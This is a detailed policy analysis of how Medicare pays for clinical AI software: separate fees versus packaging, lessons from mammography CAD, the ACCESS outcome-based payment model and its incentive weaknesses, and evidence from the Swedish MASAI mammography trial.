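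- **Price.** CMS would choose a new technology APC, one of its temporary price bands, based on costs that the manufacturer submits. These could include the invoice or subscription price, clinical staff and overhead.
- **Duration.** The software would stay in a new technology APC for at least five years, and longer if CMS still lacked adequate claims data.
- **Use with another service.** Software that a hospital runs as part of a scan or other service could qualify if it was distinct from that service and needed extra resources.
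- **Entry.** The FDA must have cleared or approved the device, although CMS could add similar services.

None of the terms requires evidence that patients do better.

The bill would protect services that CMS assigns to a new technology APC and make it easier for software used with another service to qualify for one. Other eligibility rules would still apply. This is narrower than the accounts in AuntMinnie and Capitol Releases, which say that the bill would assign all FDA-approved AI devices to a new technology APC.

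CMS usually relies on the manufacturer's figures when it sets rates for new services. The bill would require it to do so for five years. This would protect companies from rates based on misleading hospital billing data, but it would also make it harder for CMS to cut the rate if hospitals were paying much less than the manufacturer had reported.

The bill would add these payments to a provision of the Medicare statute that requires budget neutrality, so the money would come from payments for other services, contrary to the AHA's condition.

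The House version of the *Health Tech Investment Act* also has sponsors from both parties. PolicySoup's *S. 1399 (119th) Bill Overview* showed the Senate bill still in the Finance Committee in June 2026, and Modern Action showed the House bill still in committee in August. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

### Full payment when AI accompanies a scan

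In July 2026 CMS proposed to pay the full fee for separately paid software even when the hospital bills it with another service, but also asked whether it should pay less then. The AI Healthcare Coalition would "strongly oppose" a significant cut, according to *CMS signals intent to revamp how it pays for clinical software* (Palmer, 2026).

The coalition's members have a lot at stake, because a discount for billing clinical software together with another service could apply to most uses of the software. Clinical software almost always analyses something else that the hospital bills for. Aditi Joshi, who helps health organisations adopt technology, told Palmer that algorithms are "layered onto an imaging read" or other billable work.

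Medicare halves its payment for many second surgical procedures performed in the same session, since the hospital prepares the patient and the room only once. Software may not bring a similar saving. If a vendor charges $900 for each plaque analysis, the hospital owes $900 whether or not it took the scan that day, and halving Medicare's $950.50 rate would leave it about $425 short. The case for full payment is weaker when a hospital has an unlimited subscription and owes nothing extra for each analysis.

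### From unpaid to underused

The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the tools hospitals are not using would help patients, which low use does not show. The Bipartisan Policy Center says that worries about trust and legal liability also discourage hospitals and clinicians from adopting advanced AI. Doctors may also have tried a product and found it added little.

Separate payment also doesn't reliably predict whether a product will be used. Four of the software products with separate Medicare payment in 2022 had no recorded outpatient use, while computer-aided detection (CAD) spread almost everywhere without making radiologists more accurate. To show that a lack of separate payment harms patients, its supporters need an example of a tool that has good evidence of benefit but that hospitals don't use because of its cost.

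AdvaMed's response offers some evidence of benefit for two products. It says that more than 30 publications, including eight randomised trials, support Medtronic's GI Genius, which points out possible polyps during a colonoscopy. The count comes from Medtronic's own information sheet, and AdvaMed says that the product reduces missed polyps but does not say that it reduces deaths from cancer. The other product, Stryker's Triton, estimates blood loss during surgery. Studies found that doctors detected more haemorrhages after caesarean sections with it than when they judged blood loss by eye, and patients may have needed less transfused blood and shorter stays. AdvaMed does not show that hospitals underuse either product because they receive no separate fee for it. Randomised trials also support autonomous eye examinations, but Medicare already pays for those.

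AdvaMed relies on the FDA to keep out poor products. It says the agency's rules "ensure patients and clinicians have access to trustworthy devices", and it advises HHS against setting up third-party evaluation. It also says a Category I code often requires strong clinical evidence.

These checks screen out some products, but they are not designed to establish whether patients fare better. FDA clearance often requires no clinical trial, and the Bipartisan Policy Center notes there is no standard way to evaluate AI tools once hospitals are using them. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, which discusses a January 2026 *Health Affairs* paper by Sita Kottilil and Amol Navathe, says that getting a CPT code "does not rely on a clinical effectiveness standard". That is slightly too sweeping for Category I codes, although an accuracy study can be enough to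 get one.

The Health Tech Investment Act would also weaken the second check, because its five years of payment would not depend on a Category I code. A company could collect the fee for all five years before the AMA's panel judged its evidence.

Supporters could argue more convincingly that Medicare pays for many other diagnostic tests without requiring trials of patient outcomes. If a new scan needs only to be accurate and useful to a doctor, it seems unfair to require more of software. This is a reasonable argument for treating software like other tests, but it would equally justify a fee for CAD and a fee for a tool that saves lives.

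## The case against a separate fee before benefit is shown

Some opponents of early payment would hold software to the same standard as other diagnostic tests, but would raise that standard for every new technology. Researchers who studied computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms have mostly taken this position, and want large studies to show a benefit before Medicare pays. MedPAC has traditionally favoured packaging, in which hospitals buy software out of the payment for the scan or visit.

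### Lessons from CAD

Joshua Fenton wrote an editorial accompanying the large 2015 study of digital mammograms. He argued that because CAD brought no clear benefit, "we should question whether society should continue to pay for CAD use" (Medical Xpress, *Researcher advocates ending Medicare coverage of controversial mammography tool*, 2015). In an adapted version, The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, he asked Congress to end the coverage. He also wanted society not to invest broadly in any new medical technology until large studies prove that it works in practice and justifies its cost.

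Fenton's standard would apply equally to new scanners and algorithms. But Medicare could not enforce all of it under current law, because CMS has no explicit authority to consider cost-effectiveness.

Constance Lehman, the radiologist who led the 2015 study, asked for less, writing that CAD did not seem to warrant "added compensation beyond coverage of the mammographic examination", which amounts to packaging. Her group thought CAD might still save radiologists time on faint calcium deposits, and a practice that saved enough time could buy CAD even without a separate fee for using it. The AMA's panel in effect adopted Lehman's position in 2017, when it folded CAD into the mammography codes. Lehman had received grants from GE Healthcare, which makes imaging equipment, while Fenton reported no financial interests.

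By 2022 hospitals were facing the same question about newer AI. That February, Joann Elmore of UCLA and Christoph Lee of the University of Washington published a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* describes the four lessons they drew:

1. Software changes how doctors judge an image. Doctors tend to defer to a computer, probably to the patient's cost if they see its answer before forming their own, so researchers should test AI in routine clinical work.
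2. Payment should depend on better outcomes for patients. AI for mammography should lead to the detection of more invasive cancers with a poor prognosis, and to fewer interval cancers.
3. The FDA should keep evaluating software after clearing it, for example on new collections of images from representative patients.
4. Lawmakers should settle who is liable when a doctor and an algorithm miss a cancer.

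CAD would probably have failed the payment test, since radiologists found no more invasive cancers with it. Elmore later repeated the warning against hasty adoption in a comment on cardiologist Eric Topol's newsletter. She signed the comment as a co-leader of PRISM, a trial of AI in breast screening.

### MedPAC's case for packaging

When Medicare packages software into a single payment for a visit, the hospital keeps whatever it does not spend, so it has to decide whether the software is worth the price, as it would with a new scanner or another technician. If Medicare pays a separate fee for the software, the hospital only has to check that the fee exceeds the price. MedPAC argues that separate fees can therefore lead to overuse, weaken price competition, and shift costs from hospitals to Medicare, patients and taxpayers.

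Medicare still contributes to the cost of packaged software. CMS bases the rate for a scan on hospitals' average costs, so the cost of the software gradually enters the rate. If hospitals paid $900 for a plaque analysis and ordered it with 7 percent of coronary CT scans, CMS would eventually add about $63 to its rate for every such scan. A hospital would then lose $837 on each scan with the analysis and keep the extra $63 on each scan without it.

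Costly software is therefore hard to include in the payment for a cheaper service. When CMS set outpatient rates for 2023, MedPAC advised it to package more items into the payment for the main service. But CMS found that several programs cost more than the scans they analysed, concluded that they were services in their own right, and began paying for them separately.

MedPAC's point about price competition is only partly true of software, because several companies' products can share one CPT code. If Medicare pays $950.50 for an analysis, a hospital that switches from a $900 vendor to a $600 one raises its margin from $50.50 to $350.50, so it has a good reason to look for a lower price. But the hospital keeps the saving, at least until CMS's claims data reflect the lower price, and a company without a direct rival can set its price just below the fee. A separate fee also protects software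 from competition with older tests that answer the same clinical question.

Some of Medicare's prices are already high. CMS proposed payments of $401 to $15,000 for the ten algorithms that analyse laboratory results, and a consultant told Palmer there was "a bit of anger" about the pricing of some AI-only tests.

There is less evidence about overuse. Axios' *Health system grapples with coverage of new digital therapies* (2023) reports that some MedPAC commissioners feared software would greatly increase costs, but FFRCT was the only software that outpatient departments used with any frequency in 2022. Inpatient use varied more. Hospitals used the stroke software ContaCT about 98,000 times in fiscal 2022 and collected $72.4 million in add-on payments, about $740 per use. Caption Guidance, which helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart, was eligible for the same kind of payment but was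 used only 813 times. Even heavy use does not prove overuse, because billing records cannot show how many of the 98,000 patients benefited from the stroke alert.

CAD is a clearer case. Fenton's group estimated that each dollar Medicare paid in CAD fees from 2001 to 2009 led to about 71 cents of spending on further tests and treatment.

MedPAC's recent position on separate payment is milder than its earlier one. In July 2026, Palmer described MedPAC as cautioning against separate payment. In a comment letter six weeks later, MedPAC (2026) supported CMS's interim plan to pay separately for software in 2027 and did not repeat the argument for packaging. It reasoned that CMS would see more clearly what hospitals spend on software if it stopped grouping software with unrelated services. It also asked CMS to consider evidence on clinical outcomes when designing a long-term policy. MedPAC's support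 covers only one year, so it may argue for packaging again later.

### When another click costs almost nothing

The danger of overuse is greatest when an additional use costs almost nothing to produce but earns a full fee. Suppose a vendor charges $900 for each plaque analysis, just below Medicare's payment of $950.50, and spends $5 on computing. A hospital performs 4,000 coronary CT scans a year on Medicare patients. At first, doctors order the analysis for the 800 patients whose treatment might depend on it, but later the hospital makes it routine.

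| Yearly amounts | 800 analyses | 4,000 analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Total fees, including patients' share | $760,400 | $3,802,000 |
| Patients' 20 percent share | $152,080 | $760,400 |
| Hospital's margin | $40,400 | $202,000 |
| Vendor's income | $720,000 | $3,600,000 |
| Vendor's computing cost | $4,000 | $20,000 |

The 3,200 extra analyses cost $16,000 to produce and raise spending by about $3 million, although they change hardly anyone's treatment. Most of the money goes to the vendor, which gains $895 from each extra analysis, compared with the hospital's $50.50. The vendor could encourage more use by cutting its price to $850, which would double the hospital's margin without reducing what Medicare pays.

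A flat subscription moves the incentive to the hospital. A hospital that pays $300,000 a year for unlimited use breaks even at 316 analyses and keeps the full $950.50 from each one after that.

CMS refused to count a $25 per-click charge as a direct cost because of how it allocates overheads, not out of concern about overuse. But Palmer reports that the mix of per-click and bulk contracts has raised concerns about runaway spending. Lee Fleisher, a former chief medical officer of CMS, told Palmer that the agency was questioning what it should pay, given its past payments and how widely hospitals might use the software.

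The example shows an incentive and is not a forecast. A doctor still has to order the analysis, Medicare's contractors can limit coverage to certain patients, and each patient normally owes about $190. Plaque analysis is still done on only about 7 percent of coronary CT scans.

### Whether AI should make care cheaper

Two AI company executives, Chris Altchek and Adam Boehler, argue in *We run AI care companies. Medicare should cut our prices* (2026) that Medicare should pay less for care when AI makes it cheaper to deliver. Altchek founded and runs the care company Cadence, and Boehler is managing partner of Rubicon Founders, a healthcare investment firm. They say the cuts would apply to their own companies.

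Under one proposal, Medicare would publish prices for AI-enabled care five years ahead, with a cut every year. For instance, a company could receive a monthly fee for looking after a patient with heart failure and choose its own mix of staff and software. If its costs fell faster than the price, it would keep the difference. Part of the payment would also depend on patients' outcomes.

Their proposal gives neither a starting price nor the size of the cuts, so we can't estimate how much Medicare would save. If the fee started at $100 a month and fell by 5 percent a year, Medicare would pay about $81 a month in the fifth year. If the company's monthly costs fell from $90 to $40 over the same period, its margin would rise from $10 to $41, and it would keep most of the saving. A guaranteed schedule would also help companies like theirs attract investment.

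MedPAC has mentioned a more direct method, adjusting a service's payment by how much the software reduces the clinician's working time. If software saved a fifth of a radiologist's time and Medicare cut the fee by a fifth, the saving would go to Medicare. But the practice would still pay for the software, so it would have little reason to buy it. Medicare would probably have to leave doctors part of the saving. Fleisher thinks CMS is moving towards such an arrangement.

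CMS Administrator Mehmet Oz said in a September speech at an Oracle conference that AI would raise healthcare costs in the short term because it would "turbocharge" the current billing systems, but that the long-term savings would be worth it (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

His warning is about billing, so it does little to support withholding fees from clinical AI. Refusing to pay for plaque analysis would not stop a hospital from buying software that helps it bill more for the same care. It might even make billing software more attractive by comparison.

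### What packaging would miss

Packaging encourages a hospital to limit its own spending, which does not necessarily protect patients' health. It favours a program that speeds up radiologists' work over one that finds treatable cancers but gives radiologists more to do. A hospital's purchase may therefore show only that the software saves it money, although MedPAC argues that larger payment bundles provide useful signals about which software is effective.

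MedPAC's 2024 chapter suggests that Medicare could require manufacturers to show a clinically meaningful improvement over current care. A separate fee would need the same requirement, since it does not depend on benefit either.

Packaging works less well when software's savings go to someone other than the hospital that buys it. Suppose a program costs a hospital $100,000 a year and spares 200 patients a $750 follow-up test. Medicare and its patients save $150,000, so the program is worth buying. But if another provider would have done the tests, the hospital loses $100,000. If the hospital would have done them itself, it also loses the $150,000 in fees, less what the tests would have cost it.

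MedPAC would make the bundles larger, so that one payment covers a whole episode of care. Medicare Advantage goes further by paying plans a fixed sum per patient. Either arrangement works if the savings come soon enough. But when an eye examination prevents blindness ten years later, the saving falls outside any ordinary episode, and the patient may have changed plans by then. There is a good case for Medicare to help pay for software whose savings come this late, but only once someone has shown that the benefit is real.

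### The cost of waiting for trials

If a program works, patients may miss its benefits each year that Medicare does not pay for it. Long trials are also a poor fit for software. UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI’s benefit* notes that an algorithm may be outdated by the time researchers finish a five-year test of it.

Those who would wait for proof of benefit reply that hospitals can still buy software without a separate fee, and that companies can supply it free to trials. They add that researchers can count interval cancers long before they could detect a difference in deaths. Elmore and Lee accept that important outcomes can take years to study, and suggest that Medicare pay in the meantime on condition that researchers collect the evidence.

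Another reply is that payment is hard to stop. Ohio State University's *Congress considers bills expanding Medicare coverage for transformative medical devices* describes researchers' objections to bills that would expand coverage of new devices and cancer tests. The researchers warned that CMS might find it hard to end coverage even after unfavourable evidence appeared.

A simple formula shows why this matters. Paying early does more good than waiting if

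p × B × T > (1 − p) × H × (T + L)

Here p is the probability that the program works, B is its yearly benefit if it does, and H is the yearly cost and harm if it does not. T is the number of years until reliable evidence arrives, and L is the number of years payment continues after unfavourable evidence arrives.

Medicare paid separate fees for CAD for about six years before Fenton's first large study and for almost ten years after it. With those delays and a 50 percent chance that a program works, paying early would be justified only if the yearly benefit of a program that works were at least about 2.6 times the yearly harm of one that fails. If Medicare could stop paying as soon as the evidence arrived, the benefit would only have to exceed the harm.

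The formula assumes that nobody uses the program without a separate fee and that evidence arrives equally fast either way. Hospitals do buy some software without a separate fee, which reduces the loss from waiting. But if supporters of separate payment are right that evidence accumulates more slowly without it, the loss is larger than the formula implies.

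## The case for paying by patient outcome

With a separate fee or with packaging, Medicare pays the same amount whether or not the patient gets better. A third approach is to pay for the result and let doctors and companies choose their own tools, so that Medicare does not have to work out what an algorithm is worth. An organisation keeps the savings if good software helps it reach the target for less money, and bears the cost if the software is useless.

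CMS has been testing this approach since July 2026 in a programme called ACCESS, which pays organisations to look after people with chronic conditions such as high blood pressure. They can use any mix of remote monitoring, apps, AI and clinicians. CMS argues in its *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* that ordinary Medicare fees cover too few of these activities. Adapting the fees could also raise spending sharply, because clinicians' time limits the number of visits but does not limit software in the same way.

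*Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), describes an example of care that ordinary fees support poorly. In a programme at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, patients measured their blood pressure at home, algorithms guided their treatment, and pharmacists supervised the staff who dealt with patients. The results were promising, but the hospital system struggled to expand the programme, partly for lack of a lasting source of payment.

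### How ACCESS works

ACCESS is voluntary and nationwide, and CMS plans to run it until June 2036. It works in five steps:

1. An organisation applies to CMS. It needs to enrol in Medicare as a provider that can bill under the physician fee schedule, and it must appoint a doctor to oversee care. Laboratories and equipment suppliers cannot join.
2. Patients with traditional Medicare and a qualifying condition choose to sign up. CMS assigns some of them at random to a control group, which continues with ordinary care.
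3. The organisation measures each patient's starting point and reports it within 60 days.
4. CMS pays a twelfth of its yearly amount each month until it has paid half, and withholds the other half.
5. After 12 months the organisation reports final measurements, and CMS decides how much of the withheld half to release.

During those 12 months the organisation cannot bill ordinary Medicare fees for the same patient. Other providers bill separately for drugs, laboratory tests and scans.

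CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the yearly rates until the end of 2027:

| Track | Who qualifies | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with high blood pressure, or with two of: abnormal cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with diabetes, moderate chronic kidney disease or artery disease | $420 | $210 |
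| Musculoskeletal | People with bone, joint or muscle pain for more than three months | $180 | None |
| Behavioural health | People with depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

The rates include the patient's usual 20 percent share, which the organisation may waive. At $360 a year, an organisation has at most $30 a month per patient for staff, software and a connected blood-pressure cuff. That leaves little for clinicians' time, so organisations have a strong reason to automate. They don't have to use AI, and those that use no technology at all are instructed to enter "N/A" on the application form.

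A patient with high blood pressure meets the blood-pressure target if the systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers, ends below 130 mm Hg or at least 15 mm Hg lower than it started. To meet the weight target, the same patient must either lose 5 percent of body weight or finish with a body mass index below 30 without gaining more than 5 percent. People with prediabetes or abnormal cholesterol have further targets. A patient who misses any target counts as a failure.

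An organisation earns its full payment if at least 50 percent of its patients meet all their targets. Below that level, CMS reduces the payment in proportion:

share of full payment = percentage of patients who meet all targets ÷ 50

The reduction cannot exceed half. CMS can also cut payment by up to a quarter if more than 10 percent of patients start duplicate services elsewhere, such as another company's remote monitoring. If an organisation fails both tests, CMS applies only the larger cut.

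### Two blood-pressure programmes

Suppose two organisations each enrol 1,000 people with high blood pressure for a first year and waive the patients' share. Medicare's share, 80 percent of the $360 rate, is $288 per patient. Few patients in either programme use duplicate services.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who meet all their targets | 560 (56%) | 350 (35%) |
| Share of full payment | 100% | 35 ÷ 50 = 70% |
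| Medicare pays during the year | $144,000 | $144,000 |
| Medicare pays afterwards | $144,000 | $57,600 |
| Total | $288,000 | $201,600 |

Programme B loses $86,400 by missing the threshold. Between 250 and 500 successes, each additional successful patient earns the organisation $576. Beyond 500, additional successes earn nothing, so Programme A would earn the same if it helped 900 patients instead of 560. Below 250, the organisation keeps half its payment no matter how few patients succeed, although CMS can remove it from ACCESS for poor results.

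### Early participation and the 2027 expansion

ACCESS is too new to have final results. Its first patients could enrol on 5 July 2026, so none will complete a full year until July 2027. Organisations may submit final measurements early, but no earlier than January 2027 for pain and mental health, and April 2027 for blood pressure.

In April, before ACCESS launched, PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care, reported that CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations, most of which had not treated Medicare patients before. This suggests that ACCESS has opened Medicare to new companies, but it does not show whether patients are healthier.

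CMS announced an expansion of ACCESS in September, before it had any final outcomes. From spring 2027, the model will add tracks for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco, according to *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026). CMS will also extend the current one-year payment period for musculoskeletal conditions.

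### The CMS roadmap and "better than today"

In November 2026 CMS published an eight-page roadmap for clinical AI. It proposes paying by patient outcome for AI used in chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching, as Bettelheim reports. The administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care and to work with states on similar tests in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The roadmap sets a direction for future policy but no new rates.

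CMS also proposes to judge the safety and effectiveness of clinical AI by whether it is "better than today". It argues that the risks of AI, such as invented facts and biased algorithms, should be weighed against the delays and avoidable errors in current care. AI would start with lower-risk uses and gain more autonomy if the evidence supported it.

For blood pressure, software might at an early stage draft medication changes for a clinician to approve, and at a later stage send most changes directly to the patient. Each stage would need its own test, because a trial in which clinicians caught the software's mistakes would not show that the software was safe without their review.

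"Better than today" can be measured only when someone specifies the patients, the outcome, the length of follow-up and the care that counts as "today". The choice of comparison can decide the result. An AI programme that controls blood pressure in 45 percent of its patients would be an improvement in a county where 25 percent have it under control, but would do worse than a clinic that achieves 60 percent. PHTI recommends comparing AI with what the health system would have achieved without it across the population. That is a sensible default for blood pressure, since fewer than one in four American adults with hypertension have it under control. However, a patient already at the clinic with 60 percent control could do worse by switching.

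The comparison should also include patients who stop using the AI and count harms. The type of study matters too, because CAD looked helpful in prepared sets of mammograms but not in ordinary practice.

CMS may find it hard to combine this standard with light reporting requirements. At a September event on federal AI policy, one speaker said she did not want a "quality industrial complex" and preferred to collect only the data needed to show that technology worked and was not causing harm (Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*). Organisations can report on their own patients fairly cheaply, but those reports cannot show what would have happened without the AI.

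### PHTI's proposals

In October 2026 PHTI published *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*, a roadmap covering evidence, coverage, payment and delivery. PHTI warns that fee-for-service payment encourages hospitals to use AI to bill more, as Pennic (2026) reports in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*. PHTI also thinks AI could reach patients who now receive too little treatment.

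PHTI had discussed these questions in May with health systems, insurers, technology companies, investors, academics and federal agencies. Its July report on that workshop contains the following proposals:

- On evidence, AI should have to improve on current care, for example through better health, lower total costs or wider access.
- On coverage, insurers should be able to change what they cover quickly as evidence arrives.
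- On payment, rates should start high enough to encourage adoption and then fall as use grows and costs decline. Insurers could withhold part of the money until results are in.
- On delivery, hospitals should redesign clinicians' work and pay them for supervising AI.

Two of these proposals conflict. If Medicare pays only after AI has demonstrably improved care, it cannot also pay a generous rate to encourage early adoption. Withholding part of the payment is a compromise, because the organisation receives some money at once and risks losing the rest. ACCESS takes this approach, and it guarantees an organisation half its payment for the year even if almost none of its patients improve.

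Existing payment by results has not led to rapid adoption. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations whose contracts made them responsible for patients' total costs. Only a third had adopted digital health technology for a major chronic condition, and they used it alongside traditional care. *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act* (Barr, 2026) attributes the mixed record of such programmes largely to providers' lack of systems to manage and measure care. ACCESS avoids part of this difficulty by paying for a few conditions instead of a patient's total costs.

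### Choosing patients who are likely to succeed

An organisation can raise its success rate by recruiting easier patients. It can earn $360 for a patient who starts with a blood pressure of 134 mm Hg and a body mass index of 27, who needs a small fall in blood pressure and must avoid gaining much weight. It can earn the same amount for a patient who starts at 165 mm Hg with a body mass index of 36, who must lower their blood pressure by 15 mm Hg and lose at least 5 percent of their body weight.

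CMS has reduced this incentive in several ways. The 15-point target gives patients with very high blood pressure a realistic chance of success. Organisations must treat every qualifying condition in a track and can remove patients only for limited reasons. Patients who leave or lose contact still count as failures. CMS must also approve any extra medical reasons for refusing patients.

But organisations recruit their own patients, and the 50 percent threshold is the same however sick those patients are. CMS plans to adjust for risk in the results it publishes, but the payment formula has no such adjustment. The rules also allow the full first-year payment for some patients who are already at their targets, if another clinician refers them to one of the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks. Those patients only have to stay well enough to count as successes.

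### Improvement that would have happened anyway

Blood pressure varies from day to day, and people are more likely to join a programme after a high reading. Their next reading will tend to be lower even if nobody treats them, an effect called regression to the mean. Its size follows from a simple formula:

expected later reading = average + r × (first reading − average)

Suppose the average blood pressure among potential patients is 135 mm Hg, the correlation r between readings on different occasions is 0.7, and a patient starts at 155. The expected later reading is 149, a fall of 6 without treatment. If readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 14, about 18 percent of patients who start at 155 would see their reading fall by at least 15 and meet the blood-pressure target by chance.

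A programme can therefore look effective when it is not. PHTI cites a pilot of autonomous AI coaching in which blood pressure fell meaningfully over 24 weeks, but the pilot had no control group, so some of the fall may have been regression to the mean. The depression track has the same problem, because many people seek help when they feel worst and would improve somewhat anyway. Patients who qualify for the first-year payment through depression alone must start with a score of at least 10 on a symptom questionnaire, and they count as successes if it drops by 5.

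ACCESS limits measurement errors. Each blood-pressure result must be the average of at least three readings from an approved cuff that transmits them automatically. If home readings show that an untreated patient never had high blood pressure and has no other qualifying condition, the patient leaves the programme. However, an organisation can submit the final result at any time from 90 days before the end of the year to 60 days after it, and a later rise does not cancel an early success. The organisation can therefore wait for a good reading.

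The control group is the best protection against crediting ACCESS with improvements that would have happened anyway. In the first year, CMS randomly assigns one eligible patient to ordinary care for every nine it allows into ACCESS. Because chance decides who gets in, regression to the mean and patients' motivation should affect both groups equally. The nine-to-one split needs about 2.8 times as many patients as an even split to give the same precision, but a large national programme may have enough. Organisations measure blood pressure only for the patients they enrol, so CMS would need another source of readings for the control group. It plans to use insurance claims, surveys and other data. CMS may drop the randomisation in later years.

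The payment formula also leaves out the control group's results. Suppose 35 percent of patients would have met all their targets with ordinary care. Programme B, at 35 percent, would have helped no additional patients, yet Medicare would pay it $201,600. Programme A would have helped 210 additional patients, at a cost of about $1,370 each. CMS could fix this by paying for improvement over the control group, but a small organisation would have too few control patients for a reliable comparison.

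### Measures that stand in for health

Blood pressure is a surrogate measure, meaning it stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as avoiding a stroke. It is a good one because lowering high blood pressure reduces strokes and heart attacks. But an organisation could reach its target by giving an older patient so much medication that she becomes dizzy and falls. The payment formula does not count falls, although CMS excludes frail patients aged 81 and over from ACCESS and says it will watch for overtreatment.

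Surrogates are much riskier in breast screening. Paying for each cancer found would be easiest, but it could have rewarded overdiagnosis, because the extra cancers found with CAD were in situ. Paying for fewer recalls could reward underdiagnosis, because a radiologist could earn the payment by ignoring doubtful spots.

### Why mammography is a hard case

Interval cancers would be a better measure for mammography AI, but each facility has very few of them. The 2015 study found about 8 per 10,000 women screened with CAD. At that rate, a facility that screens 4,000 women a year would have about three.

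Suppose a new AI tool prevents a quarter of these misses, and Medicare pays a bonus to every facility with no more than two in a year. A facility with the tool would earn the bonus about 57 percent of the time, but one without it would still earn it about 38 percent of the time, by luck. By contrast, in a blood-pressure programme with 1,000 patients, chance would rarely move the success rate by more than about three percentage points.

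Averaging over ten years would make the mammography bonus fairer, but the facility needs to pay for its software now and may replace it several times before the ten years are up. Advanced cancers and deaths take even longer to count, and they also depend on treatment elsewhere. Combining results from many facilities could show whether a tool works, but Medicare would then be basing payment on a study, and a facility's own results would hardly affect its income.

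### Which clinical AI suits outcome payment

Outcome payment works best when the result is common, appears within months and depends mainly on the organisation that receives the money. These are my estimates of how well common uses fit:

| Use of AI | Result Medicare could pay for | Time to see it | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing blood pressure or diabetes | Blood pressure or blood sugar | Months | Good, with a control group |
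| Treating depression or chronic pain | Symptoms and daily function | Months | Fair, since patients often improve anyway |
| Alerting specialists to strokes | Disability after the stroke | Months | Limited, since later care also matters |
| Measuring plaque in coronary arteries | Heart attacks and deaths | Years | Poor |
| Reading mammograms | Interval and advanced cancers | A year or more | Poor for a single facility |

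Even where outcome payment fits well, it pays for a whole programme of care, so Medicare would not learn whether a successful ACCESS organisation's results came from its nurses, its drugs or its algorithm. That matters little if Medicare only wants healthier patients at a fixed price, but a hospital choosing between two algorithms still needs a study that compares them.

The CMS roadmap's proposal to pay for screening by outcome therefore needs care. Medicare could easily pay for raising the share of patients who complete a diabetic eye examination, for instance. That would be useful if the examination is accurate and patients then get treatment, but Medicare would still be paying for screening rather than for a reduction in blindness.

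## Whether today's AI tools have better evidence than the old mammography software

Supporters of a separate fee can point out that the software has changed since CAD. If good studies already show that today's tools help patients, Medicare could pay for them now without repeating its mistake. The amount of evidence varies a lot between tools and is largest for the newer mammography software, which radiologists use for the same task as CAD.

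### How the new mammography software differs from CAD

Engineers chose the features that CAD looked for, whereas a deep-learning program learns patterns from old mammograms whose results are already known. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that the German company Vara trained on more than 2 million images. Vara used biopsy results, radiologists' reports and outlines of suspicious areas to label the images that showed cancer, and used women's later screenings to confirm that mammograms labelled normal were normal.

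The new software also rates the whole examination, while CAD only marked spots on it. In *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*, Allegretto reports results for these ratings at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. The software put 61.3 percent of mammograms in its low-risk category, where radiologists found 0.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. It put 3.8 percent in the highest category, where they found 98 per 1,000, or about one in ten. With CAD, only about one mark in 2,000 pointed to a cancer the radiologist would otherwise have missed. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but they help explain why radiologists learned to ignore CAD and might take the new scores more seriously.

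A clinic can also use the scores to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. This matters most in Europe, where two radiologists normally read every one.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

MASAI is the trial that CAD never had before it spread. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to reading with AI or to ordinary double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, explain how the AI group worked:

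1. The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they had instructions to switch on the software's marks only at the end of their reading.
4. They were to recall women in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

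The radiologists knew which group they were reading, so they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. Only 172 women declined to take part, so the results describe nearly everyone who came for screening. Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity funded the study, not the software's manufacturer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the main result after two years of follow-up. The table combines results from the two papers.

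| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| – invasive | 270 | 217 |
| – in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

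Radiologists using AI found 29 percent more cancers, made almost no extra false recalls, and did 44 percent fewer readings. In the British trial of the older software, computer-aided detection (CAD), one reader using it only matched two readers without it.

The interval-cancer result is less decisive. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the difference could easily be chance, since the data fit anything from a 35 percent decrease to an 18 percent increase. The trial met its goal of showing that AI was no more than 20 percent worse than double reading, but it did not show that AI was better on this measure.

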